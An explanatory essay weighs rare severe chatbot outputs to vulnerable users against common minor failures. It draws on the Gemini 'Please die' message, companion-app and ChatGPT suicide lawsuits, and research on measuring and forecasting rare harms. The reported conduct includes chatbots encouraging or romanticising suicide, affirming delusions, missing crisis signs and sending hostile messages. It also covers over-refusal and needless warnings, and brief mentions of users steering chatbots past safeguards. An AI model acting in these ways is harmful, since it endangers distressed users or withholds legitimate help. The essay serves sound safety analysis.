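# Weighing severity against frequency in rare harmful chatbot outputs to vulnerable users

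## Rare severe outputs and common minor failures

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are programs that answer people in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them for coursework, programming, health questions and company. Very occasionally a chatbot produces something that could contribute to a death, such as a message telling a distressed person to die. Far more often it fails in small ways, such as declining a harmless request or adding a suicide hotline number to an answer about a crime novel. Measures against the deadly failures tend to produce more of the small ones, so there is a trade-off for the deployer, the company that offers a chatbot to users and decides its settings, whether or not it built the underlying model.

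In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a graduate student in Michigan to die. Vidhay Reddy, aged 29, was doing homework with his sister Sumedha beside him, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. The public transcript, Google's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults*, shows him using Gemini for gerontology coursework. He asked about stretching retirement income, why older adults fall victim to financial exploitation, and the definition of self-esteem. Often he only asked Gemini to turn lists into paragraphs or to "add more". After about 20 questions, he asked about children being raised by their grandparents. The reply was unrelated to anything before it, as PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* noted. It called him "a burden on society" and "a stain on the universe", and ended with "Please die.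 Please."

Reddy told CBS News that the message scared him "for more than a day". Google described it as an example of the "non-sensical" responses that language models sometimes give. The company said the message violated its policy and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. Some Reddit users suspected that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot into producing the message. He denies this, and Google did not answer questions about whether this was possible.

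Reddy's sister was with him when he read the message, and nobody has reported that he was in a crisis. The siblings worried about a reader who was alone and already considering self-harm. The message might repeat something that reader already believed. The sense of being a burden on others is a central idea in the Interpersonal Theory of Suicide, a psychological account of why people come to want to die. It is also one of eight themes that Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) used in *Risk and Refusal* to label posts from an online forum for suicidal people. "Non-sensical" is a fair description of the message as an answer to a homework question, but the message might make sense to someone who already felt like a burden.

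### Severity, frequency and expected harm

A severe output is a chatbot response, or a series of responses, that could contribute to death or serious injury. The Gemini message qualifies even though Reddy came to no lasting harm, because the definition depends on what the output could do. A minor failure is a response that annoys the user, misleads them slightly or withholds harmless help, but causes no lasting injury.

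Severity is how bad the harm would be, and frequency is how often an output occurs. Frequency needs a unit, such as per message, per conversation, or per user per week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The first figure is a share of users and the second is a share of messages, so they don't conflict, but either is easy to misread without its unit.

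Comparing a death with an annoyance takes one more number. The severity weight is the number of minor failures that one severe output counts for. Expected harm is then the frequency of each kind of failure times its severity weight, summed over all kinds. With a single kind of severe output, and a weight of 1 for each minor failure, this comes to:

expected harm per week = (severe outputs per week × severity weight) + minor failures per week

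Suppose a severe output is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as a minor failure, and a small service has 2 severe outputs and 5,000 minor failures a week. Its expected weekly harm is 7,000. A change that prevents one severe output but causes 500 more minor failures lowers the total to 6,500, so it is worth making. At a weight of 100, the same change raises the total from 5,200 to 5,600, so it is not worth making.

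The balance between severity and frequency also depends on the user's vulnerability at the time of use. A user is vulnerable if a condition present during the conversation, such as suicidal crisis, psychosis or youth, makes harm more likely or worse.

### Kinds of severe output

The Gemini message was a single hostile reply that no one asked for and that didn't fit the conversation. *It's HAL out there* (The Star, 2026) reports a similar case from January 2026, when a user of Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, asked for help debugging code and got the reply "Get lost". Tencent called it "a low-probability anomaly" and found no sign in its logs that a human had written the replies. The next month, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026), a man in Xi'an who wanted a New Year's greeting on a picture got an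 obscene insult about his mother instead. Both users seem to have suffered nothing worse than offence, so these were minor failures, but they came about in much the same way as the Gemini message, and neither user had any warning.

Harmful encouragement can also build up over a long conversation, even if the chatbot starts well. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might refer a user to a hotline at the first mention of suicidal intent, yet break its own safety rules much later in the same conversation. Parts of the model's safety training can degrade as the conversation grows. Families allege in lawsuits that such conversations contributed to deaths. In one case, over a Florida man's suicide, Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline many times (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*).

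The tone of this encouragement is often warm. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 20-turn conversations between public chatbots and simulated suicidal users, and had a language model flag nine types of harmful behaviour in the replies. On Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters, they tested a bully and a best friend. When the simulated user was planning suicide, the friend averaged 21.2 flags per conversation and the bully 19.7. The friend seldom shamed the user, but it agreed with hopeless beliefs and made the plan sound reasonable. The flags also cover lesser faults, such as playing down distress, so they are not a count of severe outputs, but they suggest that a filter for hostility would miss most of the danger here.

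Dangerous information is hard to define because much of it is harmless to most people who ask for it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own but mean something else after earlier signs of distress, sometimes from a separate conversation. Other information is bad for everybody. A few months before the Gemini incident, for example, reporters found Google's AI search answers recommending eating a small rock every day.

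Chatbots can also affirm delusions, which psychiatrists define as fixed beliefs that do not change in response to conflicting evidence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. Individually, most of these messages are flattery. The injury comes from what the belief leads a person to do. In OpenAI's example, a user who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible proposes to drive around the clock, and the chatbot explores the idea with interest.

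The remaining kind is a missed sign of crisis, where the harm lies in what the chatbot leaves out. In one conversation run by Liao and colleagues, a simulated elderly widow said she was about to end her life, and the companion app Replika wished her a restful night. The Character.AI characters did worse when the danger was greater. They fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations when the user had suicidal thoughts without a plan, but in only 17% to 28% once the user was planning suicide. (The researchers caution that the judging model may react differently to more explicit content.) A chatbot can also recognise a crisis and still respond badly. Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot, recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more flagged behaviours.

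The same chatbot products can respond to suicidal messages in either protective or harmful ways. Among 69 such messages that Moore and colleagues verified by hand, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The researchers sought out these users because something had gone wrong, so the 9.9% cannot be taken as the rate for chatbot users in general.

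### Minor failures and the trade-off

Minor failures are far more common than severe ones. A chatbot refuses a toxicology student's question, warns a historian about the content of a historical letter, or gives an answer so hedged that it is useless. The most common minor failure in this field is probably the misplaced hotline notice. Even a struggling user may get little from one. A participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how refusals feel to people seeking mental health support, found the American crisis line 988 of very limited use because it had checked the participant's location. The mental health professionals in the study recognised this drawback but still generally favoured referrals, because they considered chatbot output too unpredictable to rely on in a crisis.

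The trade-off arises because dangerous and ordinary conversations resemble each other. Deployers commonly use a classifier, a program that scores text for danger, and block or redirect conversations that score above a threshold. A person planning suicide, a novelist writing about one and a nurse revising for an exam can type nearly the same sentence, so their scores overlap. Wherever the deployer sets the threshold, some crisis conversations (those with signs of suicidal planning or another mental health emergency) will fall below it and some ordinary ones will land above it. Lowering the threshold catches more crisis conversations but also causes more false alarms, in which the classifier flags ordinary conversations as crises. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, "we have to tolerate some false positives".

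In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its classifier had sometimes underestimated the severity of content, and that it was tuning the thresholds so that protections would trigger when they should. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, which had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users with no such problems. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) reported the statement and the plan to loosen the restrictions.

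The trade-off is sharper for some kinds of severe output than for others. Blocking a message that tells a student to die deprives users of almost nothing, since hardly anybody wants one except for fiction. Blocking dangerous information deprives them of much more, because nurses, novelists and worried parents have good reasons to ask for it. Preventing a chatbot from affirming delusions poses a different problem, because many users like the agreeable manner that reinforces a delusion.

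Refusing to answer can also be harmful. A refusal that merely irritates a novelist may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, so the same words can be a minor failure in one conversation and part of a severe output in another. Goel and colleagues gave eight models real social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and had a separate model judge whether each reply engaged with the writer and whether it contained risky content. Phi-4-mini, the model that refused most, failed to engage with between 21% and 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. Getting models to refuse less did not make them safer. When the researchers told the models which themes a post contained, the share of forum posts that Llama-3.1-8B failed to engage with fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with a risky element rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

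Written instructions from clinicians on how to respond did better, lowering the share of risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons and reducing refusals among the models that had refused most. The test used single posts, and nobody asked suicidal people whether the replies helped. Still, it is good evidence that a deployer can sometimes reduce both risky replies and refusals, and that the trade-off between them is greatest when the deployer changes only the strictness of a filter.

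In 2026, OpenAI began passing notes on earlier warning signs between conversations, and it reports similar results. On its own deliberately hard tests, safe responses to suicide and self-harm risk across conversations improved by 39% with its then default model, while users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. The second result is weaker than it seems, because a false alarm that occurs once in several thousand conversations would barely affect a comparison of ordinary chats. Separate tests for each failure are more informative. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes testing its chatbot Claude on clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous requests about suicide and self-harm as distinct groups.

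### An illustrative service

A made-up chatbot service illustrates the quantities. All figures are invented except the 0.15%, which is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for ChatGPT.

| Quantity | Assumption | Number per week |
|---|---|---|
| Users | | 10 million |
| Conversations | 20 per user | 200 million |
| Users in a suicidal crisis | 0.15% of users | 15,000 |
| Crisis conversations | 1 per user in crisis | 15,000 |
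| Severe outputs | 1 in 10,000 crisis conversations | 1.5 |
| Conversations with a needless caution | 1% of all conversations | 2 million |

At this scale, a chatbot that produces a severe output in only one of every 10,000 crisis conversations still produces about 78 a year. Needless cautions are 1.3 million times as common, but they are spread across so many users that the average user sees one every five weeks.

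The service is simpler than any real one. OpenAI's estimate is based on what people write, not on a clinical finding that they are in crisis, and someone in crisis may well return to the chatbot many times in a week. The table also leaves out severe outputs in ordinary conversations, such as the Gemini message. Only about 1 in 13,300 conversations involves a crisis, so a hostile message that occurred at random would nearly always reach someone in an ordinary conversation, like Reddy. But encouragement and affirmed delusions are responses to what a troubled user writes, so they mostly reach the people they can hurt most.

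With these figures, the expected weekly harm is 1.5 times the severity weight, plus 2 million. The 1.5 severe outputs are therefore a larger problem than the 2 million needless cautions only if the deployer considers one severe output worse than about 1.33 million needless cautions.

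## What companion-app and chatbot self-harm cases show

Most of what the public knows about severely harmful chatbot outputs in real use comes from lawsuits, so the families' accounts are allegations, which the companies either dispute or have settled before a court could test them. For each case, it helps to ask whether the alleged harm came from one output or a long pattern, whether the user had shown signs of crisis, and, if so, how the chatbot responded.

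### Companion apps

Companion apps let people talk to an invented friend, partner or fictional character, and the character normally stays in role. The first widely reported death followed conversations on one such app, Chai, in 2023. The Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties, whom it called Pierre, had become extremely anxious about climate change and confided in a character named Eliza for six weeks. According to his widow, he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save the planet, and Eliza's replies did not discourage him. She believes he would still be alive without those conversations. Chai's founders said they added a crisis notice to the app after learning of the death.

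Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used Character.AI for about ten months before his death in February 2024. He talked mostly to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. When he told the character about his suicidal thoughts, it answered in one exchange that it would not let him hurt himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She alleges that in another exchange the character asked whether he had a plan, and when he expressed doubts, it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. In their last exchange he asked what would happen if he came home right away, and the character asked him to please do so. That reply would read as affectionate role play without his earlier messages, which are what make it dangerous.

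Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023 after about three months of conversations with a Character.AI character called Hero. Her parents allege that she told Hero she was going to write a suicide letter, and that the app neither pointed her to help nor alerted an adult. In published excerpts, Hero tells her not to think that way and says the two of them will work through it together. Another 13-year-old might say the same to a friend. The alleged failure is the missing referral or alert, which left everyone who could have helped her unaware of the danger.

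The case of Nomi, another companion app, is different because nobody was in danger. *MIT Technology Review* reported in February 2025 that Al Nowatzki, who experiments with chatbots, had steered an invented storyline with his Nomi companion until it told him to kill himself. A second companion did the same, and later sent him further encouragement to do so unprompted. The company told him that it did not want to censor its AI. Because Nowatzki steered towards this output, the case is closer to a test than to an accident. It shows that the app could produce such messages more than once, but not how often other users would receive them.

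### ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the conversations continued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their argument that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, since it blocks users who seek copyrighted material, but chose not to.

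OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

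The two sides' figures are compatible. If the software flagged hundreds of messages and the chatbot suggested help more than 100 times, the system had detected a crisis at least some of the time. The two sides still dispute whether OpenAI should have done something different by the tenth or the hundredth referral. I would put little weight on the number of referrals as a sign of safety, because a response that has changed nothing 99 times will probably not work the next time.

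Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died in 2025 at 24. She started using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix computer problems, and the next year she began asking it what to do about her suicidal thoughts. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports her allegations that ChatGPT at first told Alice to contact a crisis hotline or emergency services, but that after updates intended to make it sound more human, it criticised her partner and encouraged her to keep talking. When Alice disclosed a suicide attempt, it allegedly suggested a hotline again, then agreed with her when she said hotlines did not help. Her mother also alleges that Alice disclosed suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, and that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or flagged one for human review.

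The lack of human review may have been policy rather than a malfunction. In August 2025, OpenAI described a team that reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others. It described no such review for users who might harm themselves, and said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it wanted to respect users' privacy. OpenAI called the Carrier case heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT that Alice used was no longer available.

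That reply would not settle the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father's suit is one of four that the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Most of the earlier suits centred on GPT-4o, but the alleged conversations in this case took place in early 2026, months after GPT-5 had replaced that model as ChatGPT's default.

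Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas he had not asked for. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). In late March, Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. It allegedly continued the conversation and romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers. The family says that in April he told it he wanted to schedule posts to appear after his death, and it helped him.

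Raine and Carrier had both described suicidal thoughts long before they died. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), Mathias had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If this is accurate, ChatGPT helped create the crisis and did not just respond badly to it. That allegation is more serious but harder to prove, because a teenager can hide distress from his family and the police.

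Two of the other October suits concern psychosis, not death. According to their lawyers, Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted an authoritative source of information. Both allege that several months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, and both are recovering.

Not every documented case involves a lawsuit or a hostile reply. The journalist Laura Reiley wrote in *The New York Times* about her daughter Sophie Rottenberg, who had confided in a ChatGPT-based persona named Harry before her suicide. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, *Vulnerable chatbot users* describes Harry's replies as supportive but "non-escalatory", meaning that the chatbot comforted her without involving anyone else. The chatbot also reportedly helped her write her suicide note.

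### Single messages and long patterns

Compared side by side, the cases have little in common with the message that told Vidhay Reddy to die.

| User and chatbot | Relevant conversations | Signs of crisis | Reported or alleged response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre, Chai | 6 weeks | Yes | Did not discourage self-sacrifice |
| Setzer, Character.AI | About 10 months | Yes | Discouraged self-harm, later encouraged it |
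| Peralta, Character.AI | About 3 months | Yes | Comforted her without a referral |
| Nowatzki, Nomi | Staged scenes | Staged | Told him to kill himself |
| Raine, ChatGPT | About 7 months | Yes, repeatedly | Many referrals, but also validation |
| Carrier, ChatGPT | 2024 to 2025 | Yes, over a dozen times | Suggested hotlines, later agreed they were useless |
| Habib, ChatGPT | About 3 months | Yes, in the last weeks | Continued and romanticised death |

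In every case that ended in a death, the alleged harm came from weeks or months of conversation, and the user told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts before dying. The chatbots mostly stayed in character, agreed, and continued with the topic, as they normally do. None of these cases resembles a random malfunction that happened to reach a fragile person. A filter for hostility would miss Hero's comforting replies, Harry's patient ones, and most of the philosophy lessons.

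Long use also raises the chance of meeting a severe output even if each reply is very safe. If a reply to a user in crisis is severe with probability *p*, and replies are independent of each other, the chance of at least one severe output in *n* replies is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being severely harmful, a user who receives 100 replies has a 1% chance of seeing at least one such reply, and a user who receives 3,000 has a 26% chance. The 1 in 10,000 rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that replies are independent, which probably understates the risk because safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. A low rate per message can therefore still mean a high risk for heavy users, such as people who confide in a chatbot every night.

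Lawyers for the families make a similar point in their petition to combine the early ChatGPT cases, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). They attribute the defect to persistent memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to mirror and affirm the user's emotions, and constant availability, and hardly at all to individual messages. The judge in Garcia's case likewise treated the claims as aimed at the chatbot's design rather than individual messages, a distinction that Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes as critical.

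The pattern in the table may also reflect which cases get noticed and brought to court. Lawyers who want to blame a product's design have good reason to choose clients with long chat logs, and a family is more likely to notice a chatbot that a child used for months. If someone died after a single terrible reply, the family might never find it. The cases are good evidence that long patterns occur and that deployers need to monitor whole conversations, but they don't show that single messages are harmless. Preventing harmful single messages takes so little effort that deployers should do it anyway.

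### What happened to the lawsuits

No trial over a chatbot user's suicide had produced a reported verdict by the start of December 2026. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, including the Setzer and Peralta families, without disclosing the terms. Companies settle both strong and weak claims to avoid expense and publicity, so the settlements are weak evidence of whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

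In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It limited their chat time, starting at two hours a day, until the ban took effect on 25 November. This was an unusually blunt answer to the trade-off between severe and minor failures, because it took the app's main feature from every teenager, including the great majority who would never have come to harm, to protect a few from a severe output. The decision makes sense if the company gave a death enormous weight, or if it thought it could not tell which teenagers were in danger. Lawsuits and pressure from regulators would have pushed it the same way.

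Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised process for reorganising or selling a business, on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app, and a judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The lawsuits evidently hurt the company, but it has not said how much of the loss came from them, and its ban on teenage chat may also have cost it users. The bankruptcy therefore does not prove that either severe outputs or caution ruins deployers.

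*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, is still at the pretrial stage. In February 2026 the San Francisco court joined it with 11 other ChatGPT cases, over the Raine family's objection, and paused all of them until a trial judge was in place. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. By December the group had grown to 33 cases.

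The chat logs may be the most important evidence at trial, and the parties disagree about those too. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines' complaint had quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and later added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

### Coincidence and the missing denominator

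Case reports can't show how frequent severe outputs are. That would require dividing the number of severe outputs by, for example, the number of conversations, and case reports supply only a few entries for the first number and nothing for the second. Even the count of severe outputs is incomplete, because a case becomes public only if someone finds the logs, suspects the chatbot, and interests a lawyer or reporter. Public cases also get uneven attention. The AI Incident Database lists eight reports on Raine's death, two on Rottenberg's, and one each on the deaths of Zane Shamblin and Austin Gordon, whose families have also sued OpenAI. People whom a chatbot helped through a bad night hardly appear in case reports, since they have no reason to sue.

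The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to whether the problem is growing. The first petition to coordinate the lawsuits covered 8 cases in November 2025, and there were 33 cases a year later. Severe outputs may have become more common, but families also heard about the earlier suits, and a few specialised law firms became easier to find.

Causation is a further difficulty, because some users of any popular product will die by suicide whatever the product does. The World Health Organization estimated about 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. For a chatbot with 10 million users, and no effect on suicide at all, this gives:

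10,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 900 deaths a year

Nine hundred suicides a year is about 17 a week. The plaintiffs' petition cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. The same rate would mean 63,000 suicides a year among those users. These figures are rough because chatbot users differ from the world population in age, country and health. At the US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000, for instance, the 900 would be 1,400.

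Some of these people would leave alarming transcripts. Suppose, using invented shares, that one in five of the 900 had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and that one in 20 of those logs contained a severe output. Every year there would be 180 logs that mention suicide, 9 of them with a severe output, even if those outputs had not changed anyone's decision. At ChatGPT's size, the 9 would become 630. So 33 lawsuits, some of which don't involve a death, are far too few to show that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

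These cases are also far too few to show that chatbots don't increase suicides. Suppose the chatbot with 10 million users increased suicides by 5%, or 45 deaths a year. A count that averages 900 a year typically varies by about 30 (the square root of 900) through chance alone, so nobody could confidently detect the extra 45. For ChatGPT, a 1% increase would mean 630 deaths a year. Chance variation would be only about 250, but uncertainty about what the suicide rate among its users would otherwise have been is much larger than 1%. An increase of that size, or an equally large decrease, could go unnoticed in national statistics.

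The coincidence calculation explains why a death might follow chatbot use, but not why a chatbot would encourage someone to die. An authentic, complete log can show whether a severe output occurred, but may not show whether it changed what the person did. Since the definition of a severe output depends only on the transcript, a deployer can count severe outputs without determining their effect. This is the main value of the cases for weighing severity against frequency.

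Raine's long history of suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI has pointed to, makes it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT. It does not rule out that ChatGPT made things worse, because encouragement is most likely to affect people already at risk.

### Evidence that could separate contribution from coincidence

The most direct approach would be to match each user who died by suicide or survived an attempt with users who had shown similar distress but came to no harm. Raters who don't know the outcomes would then grade the chatbot's replies. If severe outputs were much more common in the first group, that would be evidence that they contributed to the harm. The matching would have to be close, because a person whose condition is worsening may write darker messages and get worse replies, so the replies could be a result of the decline and not its cause.

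Researchers could also use product changes to estimate chatbots' effect on self-harm. Character.AI's November 2025 ban affected 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds, so researchers could compare emergency visits for self-harm in the two age groups before and after it. Any effect would be diluted, because most 17-year-olds never used the app and those who did could switch to another. Deployers could get better evidence by introducing a new safeguard for a random half of users first.

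Even a randomized comparison needs very many users if it counts deaths. With 10 million users in each group, a 10% difference would mean 900 deaths against 990. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 43 deaths between groups of this size, so a true difference of 90 would be only just detectable, and one of 45 would usually be missed. Studying only users who have disclosed suicidal thoughts, and counting attempts as well as deaths, would require far fewer people, but deployers would have to link their logs to medical records, with consent and strong privacy protection.

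In a study published in 2026, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences. Worsened delusions were the most common harm, and some cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These records are better evidence than press reports because clinicians wrote them during ordinary care, not for a lawsuit. But the true rate of harm could be higher than 38 in 54,000, because clinicians seldom ask about chatbots, or lower, because a patient whose delusions involve a chatbot might have become just as delusional about something else.

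Perlis and colleagues surveyed about 21,000 US adults and reported in 2026 that people who used generative AI every day had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. The survey captured one point in time, so depression may have led people to use AI more, or another factor, such as isolation, may have led to both.

In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran an experiment that followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this result has the same weakness as the survey. The experiment was also far too small to study suicide, because at the global suicide rate, about 0.007 deaths would be expected among 981 people in four weeks.

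## Measuring how often severe outputs occur

Case reports lack a denominator, but a deployer can get one by running test conversations before release and searching its logs afterwards. However, a test can easily be too small to find rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions every day. If a chatbot produces a severe output in 1 of every 10,000 crisis conversations, a test of 1,000 such conversations has a 90% chance of finding none.

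### The rule of three

A test without failures still limits how high the true rate can be. If each conversation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* conversations in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so this becomes:

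*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if a test of 1,000 crisis conversations finds no severe outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The illustrative service described earlier has 15,000 crisis conversations a week, so it could pass this test and still produce 45 severe outputs a week. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 crisis conversations without a severe output, or two weeks' worth for this service.

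Testing for a hostile message that could reach anyone, like the one Gemini sent to Vidhay Reddy, requires many more conversations, because the relevant rate is per conversation of any kind. At 1 in 100 million, the illustrative service would still send two such messages a week. Showing that the rate is lower than that would take 300 million conversations without one, or a week and a half of the service's entire traffic.

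A chatbot can be safe enough and still fail such a test. Suppose the deployer wants to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, and the true rate is ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000. There is still a 26% chance of at least one severe output among the 30,000 conversations. If exactly one occurs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the deployer needs about 47,000 conversations to make the same claim.

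The rule also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the grader catches every failure. A grader that catches only half of them doubles the bound, to 6/*n*. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, it will report about ten false failures for every real one. OpenAI has the same problem with its estimates of how many users are in crisis, and warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

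### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An ordinary test records one reply to each prompt and marks it as a pass or a fail. This throws away information. A prompt that produces a harmful reply 1 time in 100 will usually pass, and so will a prompt that does so 1 time in a billion, but a deployer should worry much more about the 1 in 100. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to that exact prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the riskiest prompts in a much larger deployment:

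1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find *S*, the fraction of prompts that score higher, and fit a straight line: log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because few prompts have very high scores.
4. Extend the line. The highest score among *n* prompts should be roughly where *S* equals 1/*n*, so ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
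5. Convert this score back to a probability: *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under this theory, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. The method assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million), and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000). This tenfold step into the tail shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that each further tenfold step shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail about 1 time in 60, though a pass-or-fail test of 1,000 prompts would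 almost certainly have found no failures.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then split these into small test sets and large sets that stood in for a deployment. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, which went down to 100 prompts, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off.

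A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it falsely reassures the deployer. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of just the highest ones.

These tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. In most of the tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same content. They also ran a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using at least 100 actual replies to each of 10,000 prompts. In that test, the method was right 75% of the time in predicting when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

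The line depends on only ten prompts, so an unusual test set can tilt it. The stand-in deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets. The researchers expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but checking this would have been too expensive.

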